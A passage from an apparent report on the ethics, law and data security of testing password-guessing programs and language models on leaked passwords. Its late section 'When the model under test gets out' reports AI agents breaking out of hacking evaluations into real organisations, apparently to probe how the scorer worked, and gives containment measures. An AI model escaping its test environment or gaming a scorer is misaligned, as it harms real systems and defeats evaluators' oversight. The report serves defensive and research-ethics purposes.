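Even the limited conclusion depends on how the data became public. If a company publishes a file by mistake and removes it within hours, a researcher's copy may be one of very few. If thieves are selling the file, buying it rewards them. Some collections are restricted. For example, the group Distributed Denial of Secrets gives the full data from a hack of the social network Gab only to verified journalists and researchers, so anyone who passes on a copy widens access.

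Researchers should also find out who released a file and why. Thieves may have altered it or left parts out, and studying unreliable data puts people at risk without producing useful knowledge. If the thieves later release more data, people in a list that identified nobody at first may become identifiable. The researchers would then need to have the project reviewed again.

### Attackers use them anyway

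Attackers train their guessing programs on leaked passwords, so a test that excludes them understates what attackers can do. Thomas and colleagues accept this as a justification for using stolen data if the research prevents or reduces harm without creating greater harm.

That condition matters because research can help attackers too. One of the five password papers introduced a guessing program, OMEN, that outperformed the best existing ones. Thomas and colleagues list improved password cracking as an example of how criminals might abuse research results, yet their summary records no discussion of such abuse in any of the five papers. A better guessing method can still be worth studying, but its developers can't justify it only on the grounds that attackers already have the training data. They also have to consider what attackers will gain from it.

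Dittrich was also concerned that if researchers can avoid ethical review by calling stolen data public, people may steal data to make it available for research. He gave no example. The risk seems small for an old leak that thousands of people have copied, and larger if researchers pay for new leaks.

### The research protects users

Researchers have used leaked passwords to improve the advice websites give users, for example by showing the weakness of NIST's old entropy rule. Developers also use leaks to build strength meters and blocklists.

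However, most of these benefits go to other people. The users in a leaked file bear the risk because they happened to choose a poorly protected service, and many will have changed their passwords or closed their accounts before anyone applies the findings. Sonia Chiasson, a third member of the panel, was not entirely opposed to using stolen data, provided no conceivable harm could come to the victims. She rejected serving the greater good at the expense of a relatively small number of victims.

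The size of the benefit also depends on the study. If researchers raise a match rate by three percentage points and defenders change nothing in response, the work has not yet protected anyone. An uplift test has a clearer benefit when the developer has agreed in advance to add safeguards if the result exceeds a limit.

### No adequate substitute exists

People may choose different passwords for a study than for an account they care about, and companies rarely let outsiders examine real ones. Thomas and colleagues quote researchers who called it a "mixed blessing" that they could not study passwords for bank accounts and other valuable targets until someone leaked them.

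Other researchers have refused stolen data because they had an alternative. After hackers published the entire database of the crowdfunding site Patreon in 2015, two social scientists who were already studying the site decided not to use the leaked data. They might have accidentally read the private messages it included, and they could collect what they needed from Patreon's public pages.

Password researchers sometimes have alternatives to stolen passwords, such as Bonneau's counts from Yahoo or the passwords Ur and colleagues collected from paid participants. In an uplift test, the training and test passwords need separate justifications. Leaked lists are hard to replace as training data for the conventional programs, but the test passwords can come from volunteers unless the researchers have a specific reason to think volunteers' passwords would make the result wrong.

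### The research does no further harm

The theft has already happened, and a researcher who studies patterns in millions of passwords has no interest in any one user. Bonneau, also on the panel, argued that researchers can often prevent further harm by technical means, such as removing usernames from a password file. He proposed following the principles that govern research on software flaws: do no harm, inform the company concerned and get outside review.

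Each additional copy of stolen passwords can leak again, and researchers can also do harm by what they publish. Schechter pointed out that a password alone may be traceable to its owner, because it may contain personal information or a string that looks random to a stranger but that the owner shares with a partner. Quoting it as an example in a paper could expose that person. Thomas and colleagues accept the claim that research does no additional harm only if the researchers identify nobody and, where necessary, store the data securely.

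### What users think of such research

Schechter proposed two conditions for using data without consent: researchers should be able to expect that the great majority of the people concerned would agree, and the social benefits should outweigh the drawbacks. *Data Breaches* (Karunakaran, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence on the first condition. These Google researchers surveyed 10,212 people in six countries, asking each to imagine being a user of a hacked social network and to rate two of eight possible uses of the stolen data from 1 (extremely uncomfortable) to 5 (extremely comfortable). The table shows the average ratings for the six uses they tested with both bought and free data.

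| Use of the stolen data | Bought from criminals | Free to download |
|---|---|---|
| A company resets passwords that its users also had elsewhere | 2.85 | 2.73 |
| A journalist exposes tax avoidance by officials | 2.64 | 2.77 |
| A paid service tells people whether a username was exposed | 2.52 | 2.43 |
| A competitor advertises to the victims | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| A university researcher studies how people choose passwords | 1.86 | 1.96 |
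| A journalist writes about local people's dating profiles | 1.84 | 1.95 |

Password research came second to last, behind advertising by a competitor. Whether the researcher paid for the data made little difference. When participants explained their ratings of the purchase, 45% mentioned legality, while 23% thought the value of the research outweighed other concerns. Participants who had previously been victims of a breach were somewhat more comfortable with the research than other participants.

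These results suggest that password research would fail Schechter's test if researchers described it to users in this way. But the description didn't mention an ethics board, removing usernames or protecting the victims. Participants also read about a purchase from criminals before they considered the free download, which may have lowered their ratings. Karunakaran and colleagues acknowledge that privacy safeguards might ease people's concerns, and they advise researchers to explain how their work directly benefits the victims. Their survey makes it hard to assume that most people would agree to a carefully designed study, though it doesn't show how many would refuse.

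### Three different lists

The argument is more convincing for some lists than for others.

An old, widely copied list of passwords without usernames is the easiest stolen data to justify using. Its use adds little to what attackers can already get, and most entries, such as 123456, reveal nothing about their owners. But rare passwords may contain a full name or a telephone number, so researchers should not assume that the list is anonymous. With outside review and secure storage, using it to train conventional guessing programs is defensible.

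Suppose the same list also includes names and birthdays, and links one password to Marta Lind, the invented teacher, and her date of birth. If she still uses the password, anyone who obtains the file can try it on her other accounts. Researchers may have created this danger themselves by combining a password leak with personal details from another source. The passwords and the details may each have been public, but the combination was not.

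Removing names does not fully solve the problem for research on targeted attacks, because the guessing program needs personal details as input. Researchers who study only password reuse have more options. One team in the review by Thomas and colleagues replaced email addresses with hashes, which let it match accounts without handling the addresses. For tests that need names and birthdays, researchers should first try to use data from volunteers, and use stolen records only if they can show that volunteers' data would not answer the research question.

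A stolen list from a sensitive service can endanger people just by showing that they were members. After hackers published the user data of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, others tried to expose its members. Waldek and colleagues list broken relationships, suicide, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality among the consequences.

Removing names from such a list may not be enough. If Marta's unusual password appears beside her email address in the hiking-forum leak and again in a list of passwords alone from the dating site, anyone with both files can infer that she was probably a member of both sites. A general comparison of guessing methods rarely needs this list. Corrias and colleagues used passwords from Ashley Madison as one of their eight collections, and another leak could probably have served the same purpose.

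Some research needs data from a sensitive service. Waldek and colleagues obtained approval from an Australian university's ethics board to study hacked data from Gab and from Iron March, a forum for far-right extremists. They wanted to know which online behaviour precedes violence and concluded that no other source could provide equivalent data. They used six criteria proposed by the ethicists Ienca and Vayena: the balance of risks and benefits, the uniqueness of the data, consent, traceability of the source, privacy, and approval by an ethics board.

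The researchers who used the Gab data also explained why they did not ask for consent. The data contained more than 40 million posts, and the researchers would have had to identify users to contact them. This could have distressed people who had left the movement and put the researchers at risk. Chiasson had suggested that researchers who want to use stolen data might ask the victims for permission afterwards. With a bare password list, researchers would have to identify the victims first, which they promise not to do.

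### Training a model on the list

A language model trained on stolen passwords may have memorised some of them, and anyone with a copy of the model can use it to generate guesses. The same is partly true of Markov models and probabilistic grammars.

In Schechter's closest example, researchers train a program on thousands of stolen medical records to predict a degenerative mental illness. Anyone can then run it on the published records and learn which patients are likely to have the illness, including some who have no diagnosis, so the researchers have revealed something the records did not state directly.

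A password model could do comparable damage, depending on the list:

- After training on an old bare list, a model that reproduces some entries adds little to the public file. It may still be a better guessing tool than attackers already have.
- If the training list included names and birthdays, the model might produce Marta's real password when someone enters her details. This would be harmful even if the original file had become hard to find.
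- After training on a sensitive service's list, a model might give Marta's unusual password a much higher probability than similar strings. Someone who already knew the password could take this as evidence that she was a member.

Training therefore does not automatically make an acceptable use unacceptable. If the researchers keep the model as secure as the list and delete both after the test, the main privacy risks are similar. Once they release the model, they can no longer claim that they kept their copy of the data to themselves, and they can no longer correct mistakes. Deleting Marta's row from a file takes a moment, but removing its influence from a model generally means training the model again, and nobody can recall the copies that other people have made. Before training, researchers should decide who will have access to the model and whether to release it.

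### What the rules require

The best-known ethical guidance for this kind of research comes from Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues (2012), in *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security funded. It adapts principles from medical and behavioural research to computing:

- *Respect for persons* includes informed consent and consideration for people whom the research affects indirectly.
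- *Beneficence* means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits.
- *Justice* requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens.
- *Respect for law and public interest* includes checking the relevant laws, being open about methods and accepting responsibility for the results.

*The Menlo Report* says researchers should consider whether their work could harm people, even if it does not formally involve "human subjects". It gives financial data captured by criminals as an example of information that can still be private. The report agrees with Dittrich's position on the panel, but he was one of its two lead authors, so it is not independent support. It does not recommend any particular means of enforcement.

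Enforcement therefore falls mainly to ethics boards, and many researchers apparently did not consult them. Of the 28 works for which Thomas and colleagues recorded ethics-board status, 24 did not mention a board, two reported an exemption and two reported approval. Both approved works were password studies, but the researchers had sought approval for surveying participants, not for using leaked passwords. Only 12 of 28 works had a section on ethics, even though the reviewers had chosen many of the works because they discussed ethics. Only four works mentioned controlled sharing of the data with other researchers. Practice may have improved since 2017.

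In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers federally funded research on people. It protects identifiable private information, including information that people provided for a specific purpose and reasonably expected to stay private, but it exempts some research on publicly available information. A stolen file posted online could fit both descriptions, and the rule does not make clear which takes precedence. Dittrich advised researchers to let their review board decide, because it can stop a project or ask for a publication to be withdrawn if they bypass it. Boards at different universities may reach different decisions. A company that tests its own model with its own money may not need a board's approval.

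The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies as well as universities. It covers personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person, even if the data are freely available. Thomas and colleagues explain that the GDPR allows scientific research in the public interest with safeguards such as encryption, and lets researchers reuse data collected for another purpose. Researchers who do not inform each person must still protect people's interests and publish information about their research. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

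The GDPR places stricter limits on data about matters such as health, religion, political opinions and sex life. These limits make a stolen list from a dating site or a political forum harder to use lawfully if it can identify members. There is an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, but the victims of a theft have not done so.

Two statements from CNIL, the French data-protection authority, leave open whether a bare password counts as personal data. *Réutilisateurs de données publiées sur Internet* (2024), a set of recommendations, addresses anyone who collects personal data published online for their own use. The examples in its introduction are open data, news sites, blogs, commercial sites and social-media posts, none of which are stolen files. In January 2026, CNIL added that people who automatically collect online data must take measures to protect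 the rights of the people whose data they collect. Under the GDPR's definition, whether a password is personal data depends on whether someone could reasonably trace it to its owner, so the answer may differ from one password in a list to the next.

More than one country's law may apply to a project. Thomas and colleagues mention the countries where the users live, where the data are stored and where the researchers work. A team with approval from an American ethics board may still need a legal basis in Europe before using a list that includes European users.

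## Storing and analysing passwords without exposing them

A team with permission to use a password list still has to keep other people from getting it. Testing also produces trained programs, lists of guesses, logs and scores, and some of these can expose people as badly as the original data.

### What needs protecting

| Material | Harm if it escapes |
|---|---|
| Leaked passwords without names | Another copy of the list is in circulation, which matters most if the list was hard to find. Unusual passwords may identify their owners. |
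| Passwords joined to names, email addresses or personal details | Anyone can try the passwords on the same people's other accounts. |
| Trained guessing programs | Attackers get a working tool, which may reproduce some of its training passwords. |
| Generated guesses | Attackers can use the list without the model. A list made for one person may contain that person's password. |
| Transcripts of a model's work | They may contain recovered passwords, personal details and methods that worked. |
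| Results for individual accounts | They show which accounts are weak and can reveal the passwords. |

Joined records can cause immediate harm. In September 2019 the University of Chicago's security staff noticed suspicious activity on more than 100 accounts and locked them. *Measuring the Risk Password Reuse Poses for a University* (Nisenoff, Golla and Ur, 2023) reports that every one of those accounts had a password its owner had also used at Chegg, a homework-help company.

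Even when results for individual accounts contain no passwords, a guess number can be as revealing as the password. Suppose a spreadsheet shows that a program guessed Marta Lind's password on guess 4,812. Anyone who can run the same program with the same training data can produce its first 4,812 guesses and read the last one. If the spreadsheet records only "within 10,000 guesses", an attacker still has just 10,000 candidates to try.

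### Counting passwords without reading them

For his study of Yahoo users, Bonneau needed to know how often each password occurred, but not what it was. Salted hashes do not show which users have the same password, so he collected the data as people logged in, using a server placed in front of Yahoo's login servers. It worked as follows:

1. At the start, the server generated a long random secret.
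2. When a user logged in, it joined the secret to the password and hashed the two together. The same password always gave the same hash, so repeats could still be counted.
3. It looked up facts about the user, such as age group and language. For each group the user belonged to, it kept a separate tally and added one to the count for that hash.
4. It also kept a list of hashed usernames, so that it counted each person only once.
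5. The secret had to be destroyed before any researcher received the tallies.

The secret prevents offline guessing against the tallies. Bonneau considered 128 random bits long enough for this, provided the secret was destroyed. If the server had written one row per user instead of keeping separate tallies, with age, language and other details beside the hash, someone might have recognised a person from the combination. The rows would also have shown which users shared a password, so an attacker who tricked one of them into revealing it could have entered all their accounts.

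The collection program was only a few dozen lines long, which made it practical to audit. Yahoo's legal team and an ethics committee at the University of Cambridge approved the experiment. Users still had to trust the server for the 48 hours it ran, since it handled their readable passwords and held the secret.

This design preserves the exact frequencies and discards everything else about the passwords. Bonneau could calculate how well an ideal attacker would do, but nobody can use the tallies to test a language model or any other guessing program, because they contain no text to compare with a guess. They also don't show how long the passwords were. Researchers had to choose the groups in advance, because a tally for users over 55 and another for German speakers cannot be combined into one for German speakers over 55.

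### Adding noise to the counts

Bonneau wanted to share the tallies with other researchers, but Yahoo refused. *Differentially Private Password Frequency Lists* (Blocki, Datta and Bonneau, 2016) shows how publishing counts could expose someone, even without names or hashes. For example, a site might have ten users, eight with the password "123456" and two with "abc123", and publish only the counts, 8 and 2. An attacker who learns nine of the passwords from a breach elsewhere, seven of them "123456" and two "abc123", can work out from the counts that the tenth user's password is "123456".

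Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn in this way. A method of publishing statistics has this property if removing any one person's record would barely change the probability of any result. Formally, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one person, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[the result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the result from D′ is in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. The δ term allows for a very small chance that the guarantee fails, such as 2^-100.

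Adding a random number is enough to protect a single count. Suppose the ten-user site publishes only the number of people who chose "123456", plus random noise. The noise is 0 with probability 1/3, +1 or −1 with probability 1/6 each, +2 or −2 with probability 1/12 each, and so on, halving at every step. The attacker who knows nine passwords wants to know whether the true count is 7 or 8.

| Published count | Probability if the true count is 7 | Probability if the true count is 8 |
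|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 7 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 9 | 1/12 | 1/6 |

The two probabilities in each row differ by a factor of two, as they do for every other possible count. The method therefore satisfies the definition with e^ε = 2, or ε ≈ 0.69, and δ = 0. If the attacker thought 7 and 8 equally likely beforehand, a published 8 raises the probability that the true count is 8 to two-thirds, whereas publishing the exact count would have made the attacker certain.

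This kind of noise changes a count by 1.33 on average. That makes no practical difference to Yahoo's most common password, which about 750,000 people in the sample had chosen. But more than 29 million users had a password that nobody else in the sample had, and the average error is larger than their count of one. Blocki and colleagues found that adding noise separately to every count distorts the list as a whole, both in theory and in a test on the RockYou passwords.

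Their own method chooses an entire list at random, favouring lists close to the true one. If f is the true list and f′ a possible replacement, then

probability of publishing f′ is proportional to e^(−ε × distance)

where the distance is half the sum of the differences between corresponding counts. The distance from (8, 2) to (7, 3) is (1 + 1) / 2 = 1, and the distance to (5, 5) is 3. With ε ≈ 0.69, the method is half as likely to publish (7, 3) as the true list, and an eighth as likely to publish (5, 5). A large site has far too many possible lists to consider one by one, so the researchers developed a fast algorithm that approximates this choice.

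On RockYou, the distance divided by the number of users was 0.0019 at the strictest reported setting, ε = 0.002. The error in the share of accounts opened is at most twice that, or about 0.4 percentage points, for any number of guesses. Yahoo agreed to a public release using this method. Bonneau's *Yahoo Password Frequency Corpus* (2015) contains 51 lists, each for a different subset of users.

The guarantee covers only what the published list adds to an attacker's knowledge. A password such as "123456" was easy to guess before the release and still is. The guarantee is also weaker for a person with several accounts in the data, because removing that person changes more than one record. Since the lists contain no passwords, they can't be used to test a guessing program.

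### Taking the guessing program to the passwords

Somebody has to run a guessing program on real passwords to measure how well it guesses them. In *Measuring Password Guessability for an Entire University* (2013), by Mazurek, Komanduri and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University's security staff did this on the researchers' behalf. The staff could recover the text of the passwords because an old login system at the university used reversible encryption. The university has since abandoned that system, and a service that stores only salted hashes could not repeat the study in the same way.

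The researchers spent months negotiating the procedure. They wrote all the analysis software, and the university reviewed the code before moving it to an isolated computer that only trusted security staff could use. Each username was replaced with a hash made using a secret that one manager knew. The computer kept decrypted passwords in memory and never wrote them to disk. The director of information security personally checked every result for private data before the researchers received it. They saw only aggregate figures, with no passwords or per-account guess numbers. The staff then destroyed the source data.

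The university also worried that attackers might use detailed results to find small, vulnerable groups, so the researchers merged categories until every combination of two categories, such as a college and a job status, contained more than 50 people.

Unlike the Yahoo tallies, this design let the researchers measure guessability with a guessing program and relate it to other facts about the users. The program, trained on public data, guessed 44% of the passwords of 25,459 active accounts within 3.6 × 10^14 guesses. Business school users' passwords were about 1.8 times as likely to be guessed as those of computer science users.

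But the precautions made the analysis harder. Mazurek and colleagues could not explore the data first, so they had to choose their comparisons far in advance. To be safe they planned many, which required a strict correction for chance findings and made real differences harder to detect. Bugs appeared only when the staff ran the code on the real data, and each correction needed another review. The researchers also couldn't look at the passwords their program had missed, so they don't know whether those shared a pattern that a better method would exploit.

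Evaluators could test a downloadable language model in the same way, by having the staff run it on the isolated computer. A commercial model that runs on its owner's servers would need an outside connection. For a trawling attack, the evaluators can avoid this by collecting the model's guesses beforehand and giving the staff the list. This does not work for a targeted attack, because the model needs information about each user to produce its guesses.

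### Recording login attempts

Failed logins show what attackers try, whereas stored passwords show only what users chose. Records of failed logins are just as sensitive. *The Sticky Problem of Measuring Passwords* (Bohuk, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that at one of the two universities studied, about 30% of failed attempts were typing errors in the correct password, so a plain-text log of failures would have revealed many real passwords.

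The Gossamer system monitored 34 million login requests at two universities, over seven months at one and three at the other. The login server sends a copy of each request to a separate measurement service, which computes a few selected facts about the password, such as whether it appears in a known breach. Some facts depend on earlier attempts, such as whether someone is entering the same wrong password again, so the service keeps submitted passwords for up to a day, encrypted with a key held only in memory. The stored passwords become unreadable when the service replaces the key, which it does every 24 hours, or when a restart erases it. Researchers can access only a second database, which holds the computed facts and encrypted usernames.

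As a compromise, the researchers encrypted usernames with a method that always gives the same result for the same username, and the universities' security offices held the key. The researchers had first wanted to hash the usernames with a secret key and delete the key when the study ended, but then they could not have warned the universities about compromised accounts. Standard encryption would have given the same username a different result each time, so they couldn't have grouped the attempts on one account.

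Facts logged about passwords can also help an attacker. To measure this risk, the team simulated an attacker who had stolen the log and used it to rule out guesses. Logging a standard strength score from 0 to 4 would have raised the attacker's success rate by up to 20 percentage points. Reducing the score to two values, one for the weakest passwords and one for all others, brought the increase below two points.

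Logging the exact number of character changes between a user's password and an older, leaked one proved far more dangerous. With it in the log, the simulated attacker's success within 1,000 guesses rose from 21.6% to 85.2%. If the log recorded only whether the number was two or less, success was 22.5%. Early versions of Gossamer had recorded the exact number, so the team made the old records less precise as well.

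Evaluators can use such logs to make their tests more realistic. In one attack that Gossamer recorded, 29% of the submitted username and password pairs came unchanged from earlier breaches, which points to credential stuffing rather than guessing. But evaluators can use the logs to answer only questions that somebody thought of beforehand. For example, they can't check whether a new language model would have produced the passwords in earlier login attempts, because those passwords no longer exist.

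### Substitutes for real passwords

In the Carnegie Mellon study, Mazurek and colleagues also tested how well other collections of passwords could stand in for the university's. Paid participants created one collection on a website that imitated the university's own, under the same password rules. The others contained only leaked passwords that met those rules. The table shows the share of passwords guessed by the program trained on public data.

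| Collection | After 10^9 guesses | After 3.6 × 10^14 guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Real university passwords | 4.4% | 44.0% |
| Paid participants, imitation of the university site | 6.3% | 47.5% |
| RockYou | 3.6% | 47.3% |
| Yahoo Voices | 2.7% | 37.7% |
| Stratfor, cracked hashes only | 8.4% | 62.0% |
| Gawker, cracked hashes only | 8.3% | 79.1% |

With the largest number of guesses, the paid participants' passwords were a reasonable substitute for real ones, though somewhat too easy to guess. The researchers suspect that people try harder when a password protects something valuable. The gap was wider when the program had also trained on other passwords from the university. With that training, it found 11.5% of the participants' passwords and 6.4% of the real ones after 10^9 guesses. An evaluator who relied on the participants' passwords would have overestimated the attacker's success in that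 case by about 80%.

RockYou's passwords were about as close in guessability but differed in other ways. They averaged 12.6 characters, compared with 10.7 at the university, and only 42,496 of the 32.6 million met the university's rules. The two collections of cracked hashes were the worst match, because they contain only passwords that somebody had already guessed.

Participants' passwords also worked well as training data. One guessing program was trained on public data and 3,000 participants' passwords, and another on public data and 3,000 real passwords from the university. Their success at guessing the real passwords did not differ significantly. If this holds elsewhere, an evaluator can adapt a guessing program to a site's password rules without seeing any of its users' passwords. All these results come from one university with a strict policy, so they may not apply to a site with looser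 rules.

Synthetic passwords, which are generated by a program, are much less useful for comparing guessing methods. If an evaluator draws 100,000 passwords at random from a probabilistic grammar and uses them to compare that grammar with a language model, the grammar has the exact probability of every password in the test. That makes it the ideal attacker, so the language model cannot beat it on average, however well the model predicts what people choose.

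Synthetic passwords are not necessarily private either. A good generator guesses well because it produces passwords that real people use, and it may have memorised rare ones from its training data. A generator that follows hand-written rules avoids this problem, but its passwords are less realistic. They are suitable for checking that software works before it handles real data, and for testing whether an agent can operate a guessing program at all.

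### Ordinary controls

The most reliable protection is not to hold data the test doesn't need. A trawling test needs no usernames, so the team should delete them when it imports the list. The test may also need far fewer passwords than researchers commonly use. The test in *PassGPT+* used 2.38 million, but a random sample of 10,000 would have given each match rate a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, precise enough to detect the model's three-point lead over PassGPT. A larger set is worth the risk only if the team wants to detect smaller differences or study rare kinds of password.

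If a test needs personal details, the team should keep them in a different place from the passwords, with random numbers linking the two. A thief then has to steal both files and the key that connects them. The program can join the records in memory during the run, and the team can store only totals afterwards. Separation protects people less if their passwords contain their own names.

Encryption protects the passwords on a stolen laptop or forgotten backup if the key is stored elsewhere. It doesn't protect them from a person or program already using the unlocked machine, so the team also has to limit who can log in. Logging who opened which file and when discourages casual browsing and helps the team determine what leaked after a breach. The log should contain only file names, because including file contents would create another copy of the passwords.

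Evaluators should not send real passwords or personal details to a language model run by another company. A prompt that contains a password discloses it to that company, which may keep the text, let staff review it or use it for training. The evaluator usually can't verify that the company has deleted the text. If the passwords enter a later model's training data, they also contaminate future tests. In a trawling test, the evaluator can ask the model for guesses and compare them with the real passwords on a local machine, so no real password leaves that machine. For targeted attacks, it is safer to run a downloadable model locally.

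The team should set a deletion date before it obtains the data, because people tend to find reasons to keep a useful file after a project ends. The date should cover backups, trained models, guess lists and transcripts as well as the original list. Destroying an encryption key can make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including copies the team has lost track of. Deletion makes results harder to check later, so the team can keep its code, the aggregate results and a hash of the original file. The hash lets another team confirm that it has obtained the same public list.

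### When the model under test gets out

These controls mainly guard against people, but an AI agent that can run programs may also reach systems its evaluators did not mean it to. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

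If METR's judgement is right, keeping valuable data away from an agent does not remove its reasons to leave the test environment. Any outside system that appears connected to the scoring could become a target. In password tests, the agent's task is to obtain credentials and log in with them, so an agent that escapes may also continue that task on real accounts.

Every account the agent attacks should exist only for the test, on a network with no route to real services. Telling the agent to stay within certain addresses is not enough, nor is relying on a setting it can change. If the agent needs manuals or software from the internet, the evaluators can copy them into the environment beforehand. Before the test starts, they should also try to get out of the environment themselves.

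The test environment should contain no credentials that work anywhere else. Evaluators can easily overlook their own, such as a browser login saved on a test machine or a key that controls rented servers. Some volunteers will also have reused a password despite promising not to, so the evaluators can give the test accounts random usernames to ensure that a leaked password can't be traced directly to its owner.

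The readable passwords should be stored on a separate machine that the agent cannot reach. In an offline guessing task, the agent needs only the hashes, which a real thief would also have. The scoring program can compare the agent's submissions with the readable passwords after the run ends. A login page has to respond during the test, but it needs only salted hashes to check each guess.

A model that runs on its developer's servers needs one connection out of the test environment, which evaluators can route through a relay that carries only the model's input and output. But whatever the agent reads becomes part of that input, so if it opens a password file, the contents go to the developer. Evaluators should therefore keep leaked passwords out of agent tests. They can test the agent on accounts created for the purpose, and compare guessing methods on real passwords separately, using a fixed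 program on an isolated machine.

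## Releasing data, models and results

When a study ends, the researchers have to decide what other people may see. Reviewers need enough material to check the result, and defenders need enough to act on it, but some of that material would also save an attacker work. The researchers can publish some items, share others with a few people and destroy the rest.

### What each item offers a checker and an attacker

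| Item | What a checker gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate guessing curves | A comparison with other methods at every budget | Little beyond knowing which method is worth copying |
| Description of the method | A way to judge whether the comparison was fair | An idea that still takes skill and data to carry out |
| Code | A chance to find errors and repeat the analysis | Possibly a working program |
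| Test passwords | A chance to recompute the score and find faulty entries | Passwords that may still open accounts, unless the list is already public |
| Trained guesser | Tests on new populations without repeating the training | A finished tool, possibly with memorised passwords |
| Guess lists | A recount of the matches | Guesses that anyone can try without the model |
| Prompts | Evidence of how hard the researchers tried to get good answers | Working requests to copy |
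| Transcripts | Evidence of whether the model failed, refused or had help | Worked examples, perhaps with real credentials |

Researchers can often publish part of an item and restrict the rest. For example, a team can publish the program that counts how many test passwords a list of guesses contains, since it gives an attacker nothing of value, and restrict the code that trains a guesser and produces the guesses, which may save an attacker weeks of work.

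Even a summary can expose people if it includes examples. Corrias and colleagues printed the ten most common passwords in each of their eight leaks. These examples identify nobody in a large leak, where thousands of people may share each password, but the tenth most common password in a small leak may belong to only a few people. A team that prints examples should include only passwords shared by a set minimum number of users.

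General advice on software tests favours openness. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) recommends publishing the prompts and the experimental setup, and criticises the 16.8% of existing benchmarks that are closed or only partly open. It also tells researchers to remove access keys and personal email addresses before release, unless these are part of the benchmark. That exception doesn't suit password research, because the benchmark usually consists of sensitive data.

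### What recent studies have released

The PassLLM release, *Artifact for our paper*, contains two trained models and the code for training the system, generating guesses, estimating guess numbers and producing the smaller, faster model. The package is 66.3 megabytes, so anyone can copy it in seconds.

Mazin and colleagues used PassLLM and the division of RockYou passwords provided by its developers to challenge the earlier finding that prompts hardly matter. Supporters of openness hope for this kind of check. But the same experiment also roughly quadrupled PassLLM's success rate, so openness made it easier both to check the system and to improve it as a guessing tool.

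Mazin and colleagues were more cautious with their own results, withholding the improved prompts and guess lists but promising to release their code and settings. They argue that matching their best scores requires repeating the search, which takes considerable computing power and preparation. However, they also call the method "low-barrier", and their small local model found a prompt almost as good as the best one within ten rounds. Anyone who runs the promised code could probably do the same. Withholding the prompts therefore gives little protection, and it prevents reviewers from checking whether they work well only on RockYou. Sharing the prompts privately with reviewers would have allowed that check.

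Corrias and colleagues announced a public release of MAYA's code and data. "Data" can mean anything from test scores to leaked passwords, so a release statement should specify which. The paper's ethics statement gives the usual reasons for using leaked passwords, but these aren't enough to decide whether to release a guessing program. A better argument for releasing MAYA is that all six of its guessing methods had already appeared in papers, so an attacker gains a convenient package but no new method.

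Corrias and colleagues also hope that MAYA will help defenders create honeywords, which are decoy passwords that a service stores beside the real ones. If someone tries to log in with a decoy, the service learns that its password file has been stolen. Decoys work only if they look like passwords people would choose. The table compares how closely the output of three MAYA models resembles real passwords. A distance of 0% means a model's output resembles the test passwords as closely as other real passwords do, and 100% means it resembles them no more closely than random strings do.

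| Model | Distance from real passwords | Test passwords matched, same leak |
|---|---|---|
| PassGPT | 2.4% | 37.2% |
| PLR-GAN | 4.8% | 14.9% |
| FLA | 38.5% | 49.2% |

FLA guessed best, but its output looked least like real passwords, partly because the researchers kept only its most probable guesses. PLR-GAN produced realistic passwords but guessed far fewer correctly. A team that wants to support honeywords (decoy passwords) could therefore release a weaker guesser. Each service would still need to keep its own trained copy private, since a thief who obtained it might use it to tell the decoys from the real passwords.

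Li and colleagues released all of KaliBench's data and code, with guidelines for responsible use and a licence that forbids commercial use. They argue that the release creates no new threat because the data come from public manuals, contain no personal information and cover single commands rather than complete attacks. The licence may restrain companies and universities, but criminals would ignore it.

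The release also includes 3,504 training examples, which could make a small free model more useful to an attacker. Li and colleagues trained such a model on them and raised its share of exactly correct commands from 19.7% to 32.2%. But the same model reached 67.2% without this training when they gave it a short list of tools and their manuals. An attacker gains more from the manuals, which are already public, so the case for releasing KaliBench is fairly strong. The same reasoning would not apply to releasing a password guesser trained on stolen passwords.

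### Arguments for openness and restriction

Open release lets other people find mistakes. *When Intelligence Fails*, for example, reports contradictory figures. Its 20,000 user profiles are invented, so the researchers could publish them, with the models' guesses, without exposing anyone. Others could then work out which figures are right.

Others can sometimes check results without a public release, however. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks researchers to provide a reasonable way to verify their results, such as access to a hosted model. In its checklist, which Li and colleagues completed, NeurIPS also asks for safeguards when a model or dataset has a high risk of misuse. One competent, independent group may be enough to confirm a result, although more people will usually find more errors.

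Defenders also need good guessers, for example to build strength meters. A meter that runs inside a web page, like the one by Melicher and colleagues, gives every visitor, including attackers, a copy of the model. A service can keep the model on its own server, but then users have to trust the server with the passwords they are considering. Attackers can also use a blocklist of likely passwords as a list of guesses.

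Supporters of openness point out that attackers already have good tools, which is largely true for trawling attacks. A skilled attacker with a consumer graphics card and the RockYou file could train a model like PassGPT+ in about 30 hours, so withholding a similar model would delay them by little more than that. An unskilled attacker might never manage the training but could run a finished program that comes with instructions. The trials of cyberattack skills suggest that getting started is a large part of a novice's difficulty.

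The argument that attackers are already equipped is weaker for targeted attacks. A guesser that uses names, birthdays or old passwords has to learn from records that link these to real people. These records are harder to obtain than bare password lists and more dangerous to copy. An attacker with a trained guesser can benefit from the records without having them.

The best argument for restricting access to a model is that nobody can undo a release, whereas a team that shares the model with ten researchers this year can still publish it next year. But defenders go without the model in the meantime. A delay is worthwhile if something useful could happen during it, such as the developer adding safeguards or another team checking whether the model reproduces its training passwords. Waiting achieves very little if a comparable guesser is already public and nobody plans to do anything during the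 delay.

### Three levels of access

| Level | Who approves access | What to log | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | The research team, after an outsider checks it for sensitive details | Each published version and its date | The summary is too vague to check, or it reveals someone's password |
| Gated copy for approved researchers | The data holder or a small committee | Names, institutions, purposes and versions supplied | An approved person leaks or loses the copy, or an impostor gets approval |
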